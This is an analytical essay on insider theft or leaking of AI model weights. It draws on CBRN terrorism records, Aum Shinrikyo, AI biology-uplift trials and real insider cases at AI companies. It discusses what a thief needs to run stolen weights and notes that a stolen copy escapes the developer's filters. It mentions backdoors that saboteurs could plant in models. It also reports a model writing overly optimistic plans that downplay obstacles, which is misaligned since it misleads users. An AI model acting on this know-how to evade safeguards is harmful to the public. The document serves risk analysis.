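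How often plans became attacks also depends on whether one counts events or perpetrators. Ackerman and colleagues studied 163 individuals, cells and organisations, including criminals, whose involvement they were fairly sure of. Of these, 97, or 60 percent, had used a chemical or biological agent. But the study classified each perpetrator by the furthest point it reached, so a group that failed nine times and succeeded once counts as having succeeded.

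Ackerman and colleagues found the 60 percent figure worrying and wondered whether other writers had exaggerated the difficulty of such attacks. To check whether crude poisonings explained the figure, they looked only at more serious events and found that 46 percent of those still ended in use. This check is weaker than it seems, because an event could qualify as serious by causing at least five casualties, which a plot that never became an attack could not do.

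Their figures are more useful when split into stages. Of the 126 perpetrators who pursued chemical agents, 110 acquired some kind of weapon, and 87 of those used it. Of the 44 who pursued biological agents, 30 acquired a weapon, and only 11 of those used it. The biological plotters were therefore less likely to acquire a weapon, and less likely to use it once they had it. Clark and Guarrieri (2021) similarly model plots as a series of stages at which the plotters may give up or the police may step in.

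Splitting a plot into stages shows how much difference help with one stage could make. If every biological plotter had obtained a weapon, and 37 percent of them had still gone on to use it, the overall rate would have risen from 25 to 37 percent. That is a large increase, though most plotters would still not have carried out an attack. The calculation assumes that the extra plotters would have been as determined as the others, but they may have been less so.

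None of these rates includes people who share the beliefs but never plot anything. For model weights, the missing cases would be even harder to find, because an employee who thinks about copying weights and decides against it leaves no evidence. By contrast, a plotter who gives up may leave a purchase record or a jar of chemicals.

### How plots ended

Ackerman and colleagues found that the main reason some perpetrators never succeeded was that the authorities stopped them. They added that this could be another effect of missing data, since people who quietly give up don't make the news. Only seven of the 163 perpetrators got as far as trying to use an agent and no further. Aum would not be among those seven, despite its many technical failures, because it eventually succeeded. Other plotters who failed for technical reasons probably did so much earlier, when failure looks the same from outside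 as losing interest.

McCann (2021), in *CBRN Terrorism Interdictions (1990-2016) and Areas for Future Inquiry*, studied how authorities stopped plots. They often used surveillance and "probable cause" searches, which require reasonable grounds to suspect a crime. In other cases, the reason for the interdiction was unknown. The pattern varied widely by country and by the plotters' motives.

START's *UWT Program Lead Presents on Terrorist CBRN Plot Interdiction* summarises a talk by Binder that drew on later data, up to 2024. Binder said that a high proportion of plots came to light through chance encounters with the police, and relatively few through informants, undercover agents or sting operations. Binder also thought that public records understate the role of surveillance, because many of the searches probably followed undisclosed tips from electronic monitoring. If so, electronic monitoring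 may have uncovered some of the plots that seem to have been found by luck or good police work.

Informants were rare, which weakens the hope that colleagues or fellow believers will speak up. People R.I.S.E. tried to recruit seem to have informed on it, but on this evidence that was not typical. Police are also much less likely to discover stolen weights by chance, because a storage drive with a model on it looks like any other. A person making a chemical weapon has to buy, store and move materials, and an officer might come across them at any point.

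The authorities often have little time to intervene. Of the 63 perpetrators for whom Ackerman and colleagues had start and end dates, more than half were active for less than a year, and over three quarters for two years or less. Aum was also unusual in how long it pursued these weapons, about five years.

Binder counts 32 CBRN plots that the plotters are known to have abandoned, and 12 of them led to a plot with conventional weapons. In 2016 a British couple who had planned to use ricin, another plant poison, switched to a bomb. The following year, an Islamic State cell in Sydney dropped a chemical plan, tried to put a bomb on an aircraft, failed, and went back to chemicals before the authorities stopped it. Binder suspects that a significant number of successful bombers may once have considered CBRN weapons. If so, the total should include many more abandoned plots, and the attack rate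 would be lower still.

Binder points out that this switching might lead a government not to discourage a chemical plot, because a plotter who fails with chemicals may be less dangerous than one who succeeds with a bomb. But a group that wants to kill nearly everyone has no conventional weapon to switch to, so it can only give up, settle for killing fewer people, or keep trying.

### Biological weapons and insiders

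Binder found that sophisticated biological efforts are "extremely uncommon and limited to criminal activity involving insiders", while ideological groups generally lack significant chemical or biological skills. This fits the case of Bruce Ivins, the army researcher whom the FBI blamed for the anthrax letters of 2001. If the FBI was right, the attacker was an insider who already had the training, the laboratory and the bacteria.

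Binder's report doesn't list the cases behind this finding, and there can't be many. START's new database of criminal events has 71 entries, mostly from 2014 to 2023, and all the biological ones involved toxins. Aum was ideological and worked on anthrax, so the finding holds only if Aum's effort doesn't count as sophisticated. That judgement is defensible because the programme failed, but if "sophisticated" means almost the same as "successful", the finding is partly true by definition.

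START uses "criminal" for people without an ideological aim, which is also a hard distinction to apply. Bunn and Sagan describe Ivins, the best-known case, as having mixed motives, so someone else could classify him as ideological rather than criminal. An engineer who released weights for the public's benefit would be just as hard to classify.

Binder's finding supports the idea that people tend to get the ability to do serious harm through their jobs. An insider at a biological laboratory already has the skill, materials and equipment that Aum struggled to assemble despite its wealth. An insider at an AI company has access to a model but usually has none of these. The finding therefore gives more reason to worry about laboratories than about AI companies.

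Insiders in the criminal data often did something much simpler. Between 2015 and 2017, a criminal organisation in Hawaii released chloropicrin, an irritant used in fumigation, in nightclubs five times. It got the chemical through a termite-control company that was part of the business, and burgled competitors for more. It also had access to a much more dangerous fumigant.

Crude methods can also kill many people. Binder identifies 12 individuals who each killed at least five people with CBRN materials, for a total of 203 deaths. All 12 had criminal motives, and only one is known to have had an advanced education. Their total is more than a third of the 546 deaths in the ideological database, which includes attacks by insurgent armies. The comparison is rough because the data on individuals cover a longer period, but it suggests that people without ideology or much training have been a serious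 part of the CBRN threat.

### Whether rarity is reassuring

Researchers disagree about whether this record is comforting. Kallenborn and Ackerman write that the ambition of groups that wanted to destroy humanity has "vastly outweighed their capability", and they consider success extremely unlikely in the near to medium term. *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019) casts doubt even on smaller attacks. It lists reported incidents that involved no real agent or had no serious consequences, and describes al-Qaeda's attempt to obtain anthrax in Afghanistan as only "mildly serious" and poorly done. Two skilled volunteers, both retired Pakistani nuclear scientists, had advised al-Qaeda's second in command, but anthrax was outside their field.

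Other writers think people will keep trying and may one day succeed. NDU Press (2018) argued that the absence of attacks with weapons of mass destruction did not mean that nobody had attempted them, and that many of the 517 events then in START's database were believed to be attempts on that scale. *CBRN Terrorism* (Binder and Ackerman, 2023) warns that new technologies and the example of Islamic State could make a mass-casualty attack more likely, so past trends may be a poor guide. Ackerman also co-wrote the more reassuring paper with Kallenborn. The two papers are compatible because an attack could kill thousands of people without coming close to destroying humanity.

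The death toll supports the reassuring reading. The known deaths over 35 years total 546, so no single attack in the database killed 1,000 people. But by the 3/*n* rule of thumb, with each year as a trial, the chance of such an attack could still be as high as 9 percent a year. The record therefore rules out frequent attacks on that scale, but not occasional ones. It also reflects the skills and tools that groups had at the time, so it becomes less relevant if those change.

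The number of recorded events has fallen since about 2000, even as biotechnology became cheaper and the internet spread technical information widely. If many groups wanted mass death and lacked only the means, one would expect attempts to have increased as knowledge and equipment became easier to get. The decline is fairly strong evidence against a large, constant pool of such groups, but it isn't conclusive, because plotters may have become more discreet and START sometimes learns of events years later.

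The people in the database had different aims, which the pessimistic reading also tends to leave out. Most of the insurgents who used chemicals were fighting for territory. The people who switched from ricin to a bomb wanted to kill, but apparently had no particular preference for ricin. Only a small part of the record concerns groups that wanted mass death for its own sake, and most of that part is about Aum. The 35 years of data therefore contain little more than one case of such a group, and both sides can cite it, because Aum tried repeatedly but killed far fewer people than it hoped to.

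Expert forecasts have not settled the matter. In 2014 Ackerman and colleagues ranked the most serious chemical and biological threats up to 2022, placing disgruntled scientists and technicians first on both lists. The team had not scored such people because their motives were too varied, but added them at the end after several members argued strongly for it. Apocalyptic cults came sixth on the chemical list and fourth on the biological one, where the Earth Liberation Front and Animal Liberation Front shared seventh place. Islamic State came fifth on the chemical list but went on to cause the largest surge in chemical attacks in those years. START's data for the period contain no attacks with living germs.

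A ranking only compares threats with one another, so eight years without an attack by a disgruntled scientist doesn't prove it wrong. But experts put disgruntled scientists at the top because they found the danger plausible, and most warnings about AI insiders also rest on expert judgments of plausibility.

A better test would be whether attempts increase once capable AI models are widely available. The University of Maryland's *Violent Non-State Actor CBRN Event Database Search* lists its last update as 31 December 2024, so its figures predate the much stronger models of 2025 and 2026.

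## Technical barriers, and what stolen weights would change

Aum Shinrikyo had money, several science graduates and about five years, but it never made a working biological weapon. It had more success with chemical weapons. CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) attributes 20 deaths to Aum's sarin attacks in Matsumoto in 1994 and on the Tokyo subway in 1995. An AI model might have supplied some of the knowledge Aum's members lacked, but they also had problems that no model would have solved.

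### What went wrong at Aum

Aum's first biological programme, in 1990, tried to produce a bacterial toxin. Bleek cites an estimate by Danzig and colleagues that members made about 450 tonnes of liquid in all. It had no effect on mice, and a member who fell into a tank of it nearly drowned but showed no signs of poisoning. Members still sprayed it from trucks near the parliament, the Imperial Palace and two American naval bases. Nobody fell ill, and the authorities didn't notice.

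The anthrax programme went much the same way. In 1993 Aum began large-scale production without evidence that its strain was dangerous to people. Some members accidentally breathed in the product and reported no ill effects. Neighbours of one Aum building complained about a foul smell and police took samples, but nobody tested them until after the subway attack.

Richard Danzig, who led the interviews with former members, thinks chemistry went better because it depends less on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and can't get from written instructions. According to CNAS, he said growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel", whereas a suitably trained person can follow a chemical recipe. Aum's chemist, Masami Tsuchiya, was also working in his own field, unlike Seiichi Endo, the virologist in charge of its bacteria. Even so, the chemical programme fell far short of the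 mass killing Asahara intended.

Aum was also badly run. Its senior leaders managed their own weapons projects, even driving the trucks, and they often exaggerated their progress to please Asahara, so he had little chance of learning that a programme was failing. He also kept changing direction. Bleek finds no outside event that explains why the biological work restarted in 1992, and attributes it to Asahara's whims. Members looked into plasma guns, giant mirrors in space and machines for causing earthquakes, and Aum bought land in Australia where it hoped to find uranium.

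Fear of the police caused more interruptions. In 1990 police arrested three leaders over a fraudulent land purchase. Aum took the arrests as a sign that a raid was coming and dismantled its weapons facilities, which the police knew nothing about.

### Whether the task or the group was to blame

*Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program* (Rosenau, 2001) concluded that killing large numbers of people with a biological weapon may be far harder than many writers had claimed. If a group as rich and determined as Aum couldn't do it, most others probably couldn't either.

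Danzig and colleagues gave more weight to Aum's mistakes, which another group might avoid, and to its persistence. Aum kept returning to biological weapons after failures that would have discouraged most people, and it had a working nerve gas before the police moved against it. Danzig compared the danger from cults to Russian roulette, because most of their ideas fail and then one works.

This disagreement bears on how much stolen weights would help an attacker. If biological weapons are hard to make because the work takes years of practice, an AI model that gives advice will make only a modest difference. But if Aum failed because of avoidable errors, a good adviser might have pointed them out.

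The two readings differ less than they appear to. Rosenau also blamed the organisation, arguing that a cult's paranoid and fantasy-prone atmosphere harms scientific judgement. Bleek thinks bungling mattered about as much as the difficulty of the task. He adds that Aum faced so many obstacles that overcoming the first would probably only have brought it to the next.

Aum's chemical programme offers a rough way to separate the two explanations. It had the same leader, money and secrecy as the biological programme, yet it produced a weapon that killed people, so disorganisation can't be the whole reason the biological programme failed. But the comparison is imperfect, because Tsuchiya had the right training and Endo didn't. With an experienced bacteriologist, Aum might have done considerably better. The anthrax letters, posted only weeks after Rosenau's article came out, support this if the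 FBI was right to blame Bruce Ivins, an experienced researcher with no organisation behind him.

### What a model could have done for Aum

Aum's leading scientists had university training and could read the literature, so a lack of published information probably wasn't the group's main difficulty. They had a greater need for someone who could work out why something had failed. AI models now do well on tests of this skill. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, notes that in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 beat 94 percent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in the experts' own specialties.

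Practical skill is harder for a model to supply, because somebody still has to do the work by hand. A model can't provide organisms, equipment or a building, so a group with stolen weights would have to deal with the same suppliers that Aum was afraid to use.

The biggest change might be in whom a group needs to recruit. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, biology experts gave Mythos's help a median score of 2 out of 4, meaning it saved an expert meaningful time and filled gaps in neighbouring fields. Such help fits Endo's situation better than a complete beginner's.

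Anthropic also ran a planning exercise in which biologists, each paired with a specialist in using AI, had 16 hours to plan how to protect crops from an engineered disease. The two of the five teams that included a plant disease expert scored slightly higher, but the graders couldn't reliably tell their work from the others'. The sample was very small, and no team had to make its plan work in a laboratory. If the result holds more widely, a violent group could rely on a loyal generalist and would have less need to approach a specialist who might refuse or go to the police.

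A model would have done less to correct Asahara's judgment. Several lieutenants already told him that everything was going well. He could have ignored better advice from a model, and current models don't always give it. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 tended to write optimistic plans and play down practical obstacles until the user challenged it. Some of its figures were guesses. Users who knew enough to question the model usually caught its errors, but others carried them forward.

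### Trials with novices

The best evidence on practical skill comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), a study of 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. The participants worked alone for eight weeks in the summer of 2025 on five tasks that together modelled the making of a virus. Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 77 of them to use leading AI models as well as the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet without AI.

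Four people in the AI group (5.2 percent) and five in the internet group (6.6 percent) completed the core tasks, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group did slightly better on four of the five tasks and tended to get further before stopping. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is therefore good evidence against a tenfold effect but can't exclude a doubling. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

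The models in the trial ran without the developers' safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests, so the AI group had something closer to a stolen model than ordinary customers do. The participants also had a fully equipped laboratory and a stock of materials, which a real group would have to obtain for itself.

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, dispute that the result proves tacit knowledge is a strong barrier. They reviewed the participants' conversations and notebooks and found that the models often gave wrong advice. In one task, the original analysis suggested that 56 people in the AI group had planned correctly and that only 12 of them (21 percent) then succeeded at the bench. Rodriguez and colleagues concluded that only 29 had planned correctly, which would make the success rate at the bench 41 percent. Those 29 may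 have been the most able participants, so the figure could overstate how well beginners do with good advice. Still, it suggests that the hands-on work was a weaker barrier than it had seemed.

Rodriguez and colleagues also found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes, and they think future trials could find a larger effect. Their analysis was a joint project of RAND and SecureBio, an organisation that works to prevent biological attacks. SecureBio scientists, including Mak, had already argued in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills, and that inexperience is a poor safeguard.

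AI helps beginners much more with work done on a screen than with laboratory work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested 10 people without a science background on written questions and 47 people with a science background on programming tasks. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. The samples were small, but the gap between this result and the laboratory trial's is probably too wide for sample size to explain.

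More help for novices wouldn't necessarily increase the danger proportionally. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters considered a hypothetical repeat of the trial in which AI made novices five times as successful. They associated that result with a doubling of the chance of an outbreak caused by people, which would still be very serious. Presumably they expected a lack of materials, motive or organisation to keep stopping most attempts.

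### What developers conclude about their own models

Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background make and use a known type of weapon with catastrophic potential. It reaches the higher one if it could replace the rare experts whom even a well-resourced team would need to develop a new type.

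Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as having reached the lower threshold, though it says this is hard to establish with full confidence and that it is being cautious. It judges that the model falls short of the higher threshold because of weak original ideas, poor strategic judgement and mistakes that only an expert would catch. Anthropic's Transparency Hub (2026) lists the same two judgements for Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. The newer Mythos 5.2 hasn't reached the higher threshold either, according to *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Mowshowitz agreed with the decision but complained that Anthropic hadn't made clear what score would have changed it.

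These verdicts do not necessarily contradict the 2025 trial, in which AI made no clear difference to whether novices finished the work. The models are a year newer, and Anthropic's evidence comes mainly from written plans and automated tests. The verdicts are also precautionary judgements rather than measurements of an effect. MCNAIR, which published an outside review of the Mythos 5.1 assessment, encouraged Anthropic to develop new tests with third parties and run more tests with human participants.

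OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) rates GPT-6 Astra as the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability. With suitable tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. The barriers that protected Tokyo from Aum's biologists offer much less protection against cyberattacks using this model, because it does the skilled work itself and needs no laboratory. A cyberattack would be a poor way to kill nearly everyone, but someone who wanted to bring down industrial civilisation, as Ted Kaczynski did, might find a model like this more useful than one with extensive knowledge of biology.

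### What a thief would still need

Anyone who steals a model's weights needs suitable computers to run it. If a frontier model takes up two terabytes, and a leading AI chip has between 100 and 300 gigabytes of fast memory, it would take roughly 7 to 20 chips just to hold the model. At tens of thousands of dollars each, the chips would cost several hundred thousand dollars. Aum, which spent about $7 million on one failed election campaign, could easily have afforded them, but the two students who founded R.I.S.E. could not. They might, however, have found a sympathiser with access to a university's computers.

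The thief also needs software that fits the model's design. Developers of open-weight models usually publish the design, and volunteers and companies write free software to run the models. Developers of closed models keep the design private and run the models on their own systems. An outsider with only the weights might be stuck for some time, but an insider who had worked on those systems would have a large advantage.

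Someone then has to keep the model running and get useful work out of it. Many engineers can do this, far more than have access to any one company's weights. The stolen model might still be less useful than the company's product, because a commercial AI product includes more than its weights. Anthropic's testers, for example, generally used Mythos 5.1 with web search and research tools, which a thief would have to replace.

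None of this is as difficult as growing a dangerous organism. Software gives fairly clear feedback, and an engineer who makes a mistake usually finds out within minutes, whereas Aum's biologists could work for months on something harmless without realizing it.

### How much a stolen model adds to open ones

The best open-weight models trail the best public closed models by some months. A group that wants AI help can legally download an open-weight model without needing an insider. The extra danger from stealing a closed model therefore depends on what it can do that open models can't yet, and on which safeguards the thief avoids.

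For help with known weapons, the difference may already be small. Anthropic treats even Haiku 5.5, its small and fast model, as having reached the lower threshold, although it scored below Claude Opus 5 on the related tests. An open-weight model only months behind the best could easily be as capable as Haiku. If so, a group trying to make a known weapon would gain relatively little from stealing a bigger model. The gain would be much larger if a closed model reached the higher threshold while the open ones were still below it. It would also be larger if the developer had not yet released the stolen model.

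Capability is a matter of degree, and a model that gives somewhat better advice might save a struggling group months. A stolen closed model might also contain information that an equally capable open model lacks, if the open model's developer had removed dangerous material from its training data.

A few developers now test for this difference directly. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial of whether its model Beam gave novices more help than Kimi K3, an existing Chinese model, with planning how to make a dangerous virus. The comparison is sensible because a new model adds danger only if it helps more than what people already have. But the trial was small, covered a single virus and took place entirely on paper. Reflection says the study was not statistically significant and couldn't capture laboratory skill or access to materials.

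A stolen copy of a model's weights would not include the developer's real-time filters or its checks on who is asking. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two as the same underlying model. Fable is open to everyone and has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards, while Mythos is for organisations that apply for access. This distinction would not restrict someone who had stolen the weights. Anthropic was worried enough about misuse to launch an earlier version, Fable 5, with almost all biology questions blocked.

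Like a stolen model, an open-weight model runs without its developer's filters. A group that stole a model instead of downloading an open-weight one would gain some capability but no additional freedom from supervision.

### A private copy and a public release

A small group with a private copy of the weights has to supply everything else itself: computers, engineers, someone skilled at laboratory work, and a leader who doesn't interfere. Most groups would have far fewer people to choose from than Aum did. If one person in 10,000 had the right biological training, a group of 12 chosen without regard to their jobs would have about a 0.1 percent chance of including one.

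Releasing the weights removes this difficulty, because the thief's group no longer needs to include someone with the skill. If 100,000 people downloaded the model, about ten would have that training, and the person who released it wouldn't need to know any of them. Almost certainly none of the ten would want to hurt anybody. But the number of downloads has no upper limit, and governments can download the weights too. Anthropic cites a US intelligence assessment that several states probably have active chemical or biological weapons programmes, and argues that access to the raw capabilities of frontier models could speed these up. States already have laboratories and trained staff, so the barriers that a model doesn't affect would hold them back less than they did Aum.

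A release has some advantages for defenders over a secret theft. The developer and the authorities would know about it, could study what the model made possible, and could warn the companies that sell sensitive materials. Security researchers could use the same model to find and repair flaws. The extra danger would also shrink as legally published models caught up, which might take only months at the present gap. The harm people could do in that time would depend on the type of attack. A capable model can find software flaws in hours or days, while a group starting on a biological weapon would probably still lack a laboratory after those months.

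## Insider cases and leaks at AI companies so far

What a thief could do with a frontier model remains untested. Bengio and colleagues reported no publicly confirmed thefts of model weights as of December 2025, and there were still none in early December 2026.

Developers have nevertheless lost control of weights they meant to keep. In October 2022 someone broke into the code repositories of NovelAI, a small company that sells AI-written stories and anime-style pictures, and copies of its image model soon appeared on file-sharing networks. NovelAI confirmed the break-in and the loss of proprietary software. This looks very much like a theft of weights, though by an outsider. Bengio and colleagues write about general-purpose AI, which may explain why a specialised image model doesn't change their count. Meta and the French company Mistral lost control of language models when people with legitimate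 copies passed them on.

### LLaMA and Mistral

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four language models, on 24 February 2023. It published a paper describing them but gave the weights only to researchers whose applications it approved case by case. A week later, an anonymous user of the message board 4chan posted a link that let anyone download the weights. Someone then proposed adding the link to Meta's instructions on GitHub, saying this would save Meta bandwidth.

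Meta asked websites to take copies down and kept giving the model to approved researchers. Within days, hobbyists were running the smallest version on laptops. That June, two US senators complained in a letter to Mark Zuckerberg that Meta had done too little to prevent the leak. In July, Meta published the next version, Llama 2, for almost anyone to download.

Nobody has publicly identified the LLaMA leaker. Many people on 4chan wanted a chatbot that no company could censor or switch off, so a belief in open access is a reasonable guess at the motive, but a wish to impress strangers or simple mischief would explain the leak just as well.

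In late January 2024, an anonymous account uploaded a model called miqu-1-70b to Hugging Face, and users noticed that its answers resembled those of Mistral's commercial model. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, soon confirmed the leak, saying that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer had released a compressed, watermarked copy of an old model. He seemed relaxed about it, and suggested on the download page that the uploader might consider crediting Mistral.

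The only public account of that employee's motive is the description "over-enthusiastic", which comes from someone with an interest in making the leak sound harmless. It suggests that the employee was excited about the technology rather than stealing for a buyer or acting for a cause.

Both leakers probably count as insiders under CISA's broad definition. A strict count of thefts excludes them because neither had to steal a copy, but the developers could not recall the weights, just as they could not have after a theft. RAND's tally of one leaked leading model, or arguably two, is therefore a better measure than a count of thefts of how often developers have lost control of their weights.

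The LLaMA leak was close to inevitable given how Meta distributed the model. If Meta had approved 500 people by the end of the first week, and each independently had a 99.5 percent chance of keeping the copy private, the chance of at least one leak would have been about 92 percent. Developers of closed models now generally keep the weights to themselves, so a similar leak today would more likely start with an employee or with a company that hosts the model.

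### Trade secrets

Employees have also taken secrets other than weights. The best-documented case is that of Linwei Ding, a software engineer Google hired in 2019. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Ex-Google engineer charged with stealing AI trade secrets* (2024), he had access to confidential information about the company's supercomputing data centres. From May 2022 he spent about a year uploading Google files to a personal account. The files described Google's AI chips and the software that makes thousands of chips work together to train a model.

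The U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft* alleges that Ding was secretly working for two Chinese technology companies at the same time. One had offered him the post of chief technology officer at about $14,800 a month, and he had founded the other.

Google was slow to notice the uploads. In December 2023 it detected some new ones and asked Ding about them. He said he had wanted evidence of his work and assured the company that he had deleted the files. After he resigned later that month, Google learned that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the head of his own company. It then looked further back and found the earlier uploads.

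A federal jury in San Francisco convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage (stealing trade secrets to benefit a foreign government). Each theft count carries up to 10 years in prison and each espionage count up to 15, according to the U.S. Department of Justice.

Money and career explain most of what Ding did. In his application to a Chinese talent programme, he promised China computing infrastructure "on par with the international level". That might be patriotism, but applicants for government support usually say they will help the country.

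In August 2025, Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, sued a former engineer, accusing him of copying confidential material about its Grok model before a planned move to OpenAI, after he had sold about $7 million of xAI shares. The motive for the alleged copying also seems to be career. In another case, the U.S. Department of Justice's *Silicon Valley Engineers Charged With Stealing Trade Secrets From Leading Tech Companies* announced the indictment of three engineers accused of taking secrets from Google and other firms and moving confidential data to places including Iran. The destination raises the possibility of loyalty to a state, but it doesn't establish the engineers' motive or guilt.

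Court cases probably overstate the share of insiders who act for money or a foreign state. To convict someone of trade secret theft under US federal law, prosecutors must prove that the defendant intended to benefit someone other than the owner economically. For economic espionage, they must prove that the defendant intended to benefit a foreign government. An insider who was also being paid by another employer is therefore much easier to prosecute under these laws than one who expected nothing in return.

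### Sabotage at ByteDance

ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, dismissed an intern in August 2024 for maliciously interfering with the training of its models. It confirmed the dismissal in October, after rumours spread that the intern had disrupted more than 8,000 processors and cost the company tens of millions of dollars. ByteDance called those figures seriously exaggerated and said its commercial products were unaffected. In November it sued him in a Beijing court for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million.

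Chinese media reported that the intern was unhappy with how his team allocated computing power. If so, this was an ordinary workplace grievance, though a serious one for a researcher who needed processors to train large models. He was also very able, and in December a paper he had written with ByteDance colleagues won a best-paper award at NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences.

ByteDance noticed the interference because training runs went wrong. A subtler saboteur could leave a backdoor in a model, so that it behaves normally until a particular trigger appears. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) reports on a US intelligence research programme that spent several years looking for ways to detect such backdoors. The methods that examine a model's weights worked much better on small models than on large ones. Even after finding a backdoor,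 defenders couldn't be certain they had removed it completely. Sabotage of a model might therefore stay hidden for as long as a theft, unlike the damage at Koeberg and Doel.

### The recording device at OpenAI

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder hidden in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Employee Charged Over Hidden Recording Device* (2026) summarises the criminal complaint against Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer whom federal agents arrested on 9 October. Prosecutors say security cameras recorded him near the room on several dates, although he was not authorised to enter it. They also say he left a bag in another room on 5 October, and that security staff found his wallet and a second, similar recorder inside.

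OpenAI called the device sophisticated and said it had evidence that Alfozan planned to plant more. It also said it had "no indications" that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data, according to BNN Bloomberg's *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of placing recording device* (2026). A recorder in a meeting room would pick up people discussing plans and opinions rather than collect weights.

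In a court filing opposing bail, prosecutors alleged that a Saudi royal, whom they didn't name, exchanged frequent WhatsApp messages with Alfozan in 2025 and 2026 and was recruiting him for a job on a Saudi AI project. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Engineer Ordered Held Pending Trial* (2026), the royal wrote that Saudi Arabia needed Alfozan more than the United States did. Alfozan allegedly answered "100", which prosecutors took as agreement. Reuters also reports that he allegedly used an internal AI tool to look up which OpenAI officials were likely to meet Saudi ministers.

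Alfozan has pleaded not guilty to one count of intercepting oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison. His trial will begin on 20 January 2027 (Constantin, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial*). His lawyer has called the allegations "wholly out of character" (Forlini, 2026, *Lawyer of arrested OpenAI engineer says allegations are 'wholly out of character'*).

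So far, the court case against Alfozan has been narrower than the publicity around it. His lawyers wrote in November that prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence that he was stealing trade secrets or working as an unregistered Saudi agent, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bugging Case* (2026). Prosecutors replied that their investigation wasn't over. On 24 November Judge Alex Tse ordered his release on a $1 million bond, saying "there is no spy story that we are talking about right now", as quoted in Deccan Chronicle's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026). The next day, prosecutors asked a court to revoke the order because of his ties to Saudi Arabia, and KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* reported that a judge would hear the request on 3 December.

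No public evidence suggests that Alfozan had an ideological motive. The messages, if genuine, concern a job offer that appealed to national loyalty, but the offer doesn't explain the recorder.

### What OpenAI's staff had warned about

Some former OpenAI employees were not surprised by the recorder's discovery. Five people familiar with the matter told Reuters, in the article AsiaOne carried in November 2026, that staff had been raising security concerns since before ChatGPT came out in late 2022. Staff had taken these concerns to senior leaders and the board, and some came to believe that management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic.

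Much of the concern was about how many people had access to sensitive information. OpenAI kept most of its code in one shared repository, and anyone with access to it could read technical details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their job. The repository was large and confusing, which may once have discouraged snooping, but an AI agent can now search it. Staff also worried about research documents on GitHub and Slack, though OpenAI and one of the five people said the company had since restricted access to sensitive work.

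OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in protection against insiders, criminals and states, and that its recent actions show the programme is working. It said it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict controls, and that the shared repository contains neither the weights nor critical details of its models. Two people told Reuters that a senior executive, Thibault Sottiaux, now leads an effort to secure the company's internal systems. One of them said he moved a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to security work in August. This suggests management had come to think the critics were at least partly right.

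Both accounts can be true, because a company can guard its weights closely and still let too many employees read its code. But broad access to code could also let someone who steals the weights run the model. If OpenAI is right that the shared repository lacks the critical details, this access is less of a risk to weights than to trade secrets of the kind Ding took.

Leopold Aschenbrenner had made similar criticisms under his own name. He was a researcher on the OpenAI team working to control AI systems smarter than people, and he sent the board a memo warning that the company's security was too weak to stop foreign spies from stealing its secrets. OpenAI dismissed him in April 2024 for allegedly leaking information. He said the leak was a safety planning document that he had sent to three outside researchers for comments after checking it for sensitive information. He believed the memo had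 contributed to his dismissal, but OpenAI denied this.

### How few cases look ideological

The eight episodes involving people with legitimate access differ in what the person did and, as far as anyone can tell, why:

| Case | What the person did or allegedly did | Apparent motive |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, 2023 | Published weights | Unknown, possibly belief in openness |
| Mistral customer's employee, 2024 | Published weights | Enthusiasm, according to Mistral |
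| Linwei Ding, Google | Took data-centre secrets | Money and career, to China's benefit |
| Former xAI engineer, 2025 | Copied material about Grok | Career |
| Three Silicon Valley engineers | Took trade secrets | Unclear, possibly ties to Iran |
| ByteDance intern, 2024 | Disrupted training | Grievance, according to press reports |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner, 2024 | Shared a planning document | Concern about safety, by his account |
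| Abdulrahman Alfozan, 2026 | Hid a recorder | Unclear, possibly a job offer or national loyalty |

Only Aschenbrenner seems to have acted mainly from conviction, and he shared a document about safety. If both people who published weights acted from a belief in openness, conviction would account for three of the eight cases. There is no sign that anyone in these cases wanted to cause mass death.

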